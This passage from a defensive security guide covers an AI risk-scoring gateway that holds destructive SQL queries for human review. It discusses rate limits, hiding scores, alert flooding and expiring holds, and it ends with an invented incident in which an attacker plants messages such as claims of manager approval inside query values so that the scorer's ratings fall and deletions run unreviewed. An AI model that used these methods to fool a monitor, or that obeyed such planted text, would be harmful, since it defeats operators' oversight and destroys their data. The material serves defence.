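A limit on failures suits this attack better. Suppose that after holding three copies of a pattern, the gateway sends all further copies to a person for the rest of the day. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, the attacker's chance of an automatic approval that day is about 14%, compared with 46% for twelve unrestricted attempts. MITRE and OWASP note that attackers can avoid limits by spreading requests across accounts, so the gateway should also count failures across accounts. Developers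 honestly revising a query will also reach the limit and have to wait.

Operators can also withhold scores from the people who send queries. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* describes attackers finding scores in logs or in a system's replies and using them to develop attacks. MITRE recommends hiding scores or making them less precise, for example by showing a broad band instead of an exact number. OWASP cautions that attackers can still learn by making small changes to their queries and watching whether the output changes.

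Withholding scores can also deprive the defender of the early warning that a gradual decline in scores provides. It is still usually worthwhile, because an attacker who can't see the scores needs more attempts on average, and every failed attempt goes to a human reviewer.

Once a group's spread exceeds the limit, the gateway could also use the higher of the query's own score and the median of the group's earlier scores. In the suspect series, the eighth query scores 22, but the median of the first seven scores is 61, so the query would wait for review. The same rule would hold the eleventh and twelfth queries, which score 12 and 18.

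Using the highest earlier score would be stricter, but a single high-scoring query could then delay an application's normal work. The median is harder to move, although an attacker could lower it by sending many harmless queries with the same pattern. The rule also has to compare only queries with similar row counts, or a deletion of one record would be given the score of a deletion of thousands.

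MITRE describes a related defence that combines several different models so that an input that fools one can't control the result. To limit the extra computation, a gateway could send a second model only the groups of similar queries whose scores vary widely. The two models will disagree on some harmless queries, and a text that fools both would still pass.

Of these measures, only repairing the application closes an outside attacker's route. Administrators can also remove any permission to delete that the application doesn't need. A repair may take days, and it won't stop an employee with a legitimate account.

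NIST also discusses letting an attacker continue in an isolated environment to gather evidence. It warns that delaying containment can be dangerous and recommends consulting the legal department first. With a query gateway, letting the attacker continue is seldom necessary because the log already holds every version of the query they tried.

Each measure should have an end date from the start. NIST distinguishes emergency workarounds that last hours, temporary ones that last perhaps two weeks, and permanent solutions. Under that scheme, a threshold of 0 is an emergency measure, a pattern hold is temporary, and a repair is permanent.

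### Attackers who trigger alerts on purpose

A monitor that holds queries for review gives attackers a new way to target the reviewers. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who send large numbers of low-severity events, or actions that need human approval, to waste reviewers' time. On a query gateway, an attacker could send hundreds of suspicious deletions and hope that a tired reviewer approves the one the attacker wants to run.

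An attacker could also try to make the defence too expensive. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers attacks that undermine confidence in an AI system until its owners waste money repairing it and do its work by hand. If every probing alert set the threshold to 0 for all roles, a few crafted queries would be enough to cause this. Staff might then restore automatic approval too early or disable the monitor.

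The monitor creates only part of this problem, because a gateway that holds destructive queries for review lets an attacker fill the queue even without alerts about score spread. But automatic holds add the risk of blocking legitimate work, so operators should design them with attackers in mind.

Grouping alerts by sender as well as by pattern helps most against flooding. If an attacker sends 500 deletions with 500 different structures, reading them separately at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. Grouping them by network address produces one alert, and the flood itself is a good reason to block that address. The gateway can also limit how many queries one sender may have waiting at once. It should reject any held query that expires before anyone reviews it, because otherwise an attacker could get queries through by making the queue long enough.

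Narrow holds reduce disruption for honest users. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a web page often has to add a condition that the application never uses, which gives the query a different fingerprint from normal traffic. Holding only queries with that fingerprint delays nobody else. If the attacker can place text inside a value that the application already sends, the attack will have the same fingerprint as normal queries, and some honest queries will wait. The gateway can reduce these delays by holding only queries from the suspect address or session, if the application passes that information on.

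Holds should also expire, for example after four hours. An attacker could keep renewing a hold by sending another suspicious query just before it ends, so a person should approve each renewal. That person may decide to block the sender instead of delaying the application for another four hours.

### A worked incident

This invented incident uses the suspect series of scores. An online shop's search page has an SQL injection flaw, and an attacker wants to use it to delete records of fraudulent orders, one at a time. Every query has the pattern `DELETE FROM orders WHERE ref = $1 AND $2 <> $3`, and the attacker writes messages to the model in the second value. The auto-approval threshold is 30. The monitor is in its trial period, so it raises alerts but doesn't hold queries itself.

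| Time | Scores | Outcome | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:30 | 63, 61, 64, 48 | Reviewers reject all four | None |
| 14:40 | 62 | Reviewer rejects it | Level 1, then level 2 |
| 14:50–15:00 | 35, 60 | Reviewers reject both | Level 2 continues |
| 15:10 | 22 | Runs without review | Level 3 |
| 15:12–15:22 | 57, 31 | Reviewers reject both | Level 3 continues |
| 15:32–15:34 | 12, 18 | Both run without review | Level 3 continues |

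The first five scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, above the limit of 6.4 for five scores with a baseline standard deviation of 3 and no large jumps. The monitor therefore logs the pattern and replays each text five times. The average scores for the five texts are 62, 62, 63, 48 and 62. After allowing for the scorer's noise, which has a variance of 9, the variance due to differences between the texts is about 39, and the monitor opens a case at 14:42. The eighth query runs at 15:10, before any analyst has read the case, and the monitor pages the engineer on call.

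She reaches her computer at 15:35 and sets the threshold to 0 for the shop's role. Then she reads the twelve texts side by side. The first three have single letters in the second value, while most of the later ones claim that the order is a test record or that a manager has approved the deletion. She replaces the message in the eleventh query with a meaningless string and scores both versions five times. The original's average score is 14 and the neutral copy's is 62.

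In the log, the model version and prompt are the same throughout, and no calls failed. Each query would delete one row, so row count doesn't explain the different scores. All twelve queries came through the search page from one network address. A wider search for that address finds a thirteenth query, which deleted a row from the `refunds` table. It was the only query with its pattern and scored 26, so it raised no alert. In total, the attacker has deleted three orders and one refund.

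The engineer declares a security incident and blocks the address. The shop's developers take the search page offline that evening and repair it the next day. A database administrator checks the latest backup for signs of tampering, as NIST recommends, and restores the four rows. Two days after the attack, testers confirm that the flaw is fixed, and the engineer returns the threshold to 30. The shop's role normally gets 60 automatic approvals a day, so reviewers handled about 120 extra queries.

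Before closing the incident, the team writes the after-action report that NIST calls for, covering the attack, the response and the lessons. It also removes all thirteen queries from the monitor's baseline and keeps them as test cases to be rescored whenever the model or its prompt changes.

The report's main recommendation is to hold a pattern automatically at level 2. A hold from 14:42 would have sent the queries that scored 22, 12 and 18 to a reviewer without delaying any customers, because the shop's own software never uses that pattern. The refund deletion would still have run. Stopping it would have required a threshold of 0 for the shop's whole role, which would also have held the shop's ordinary deletions for review.
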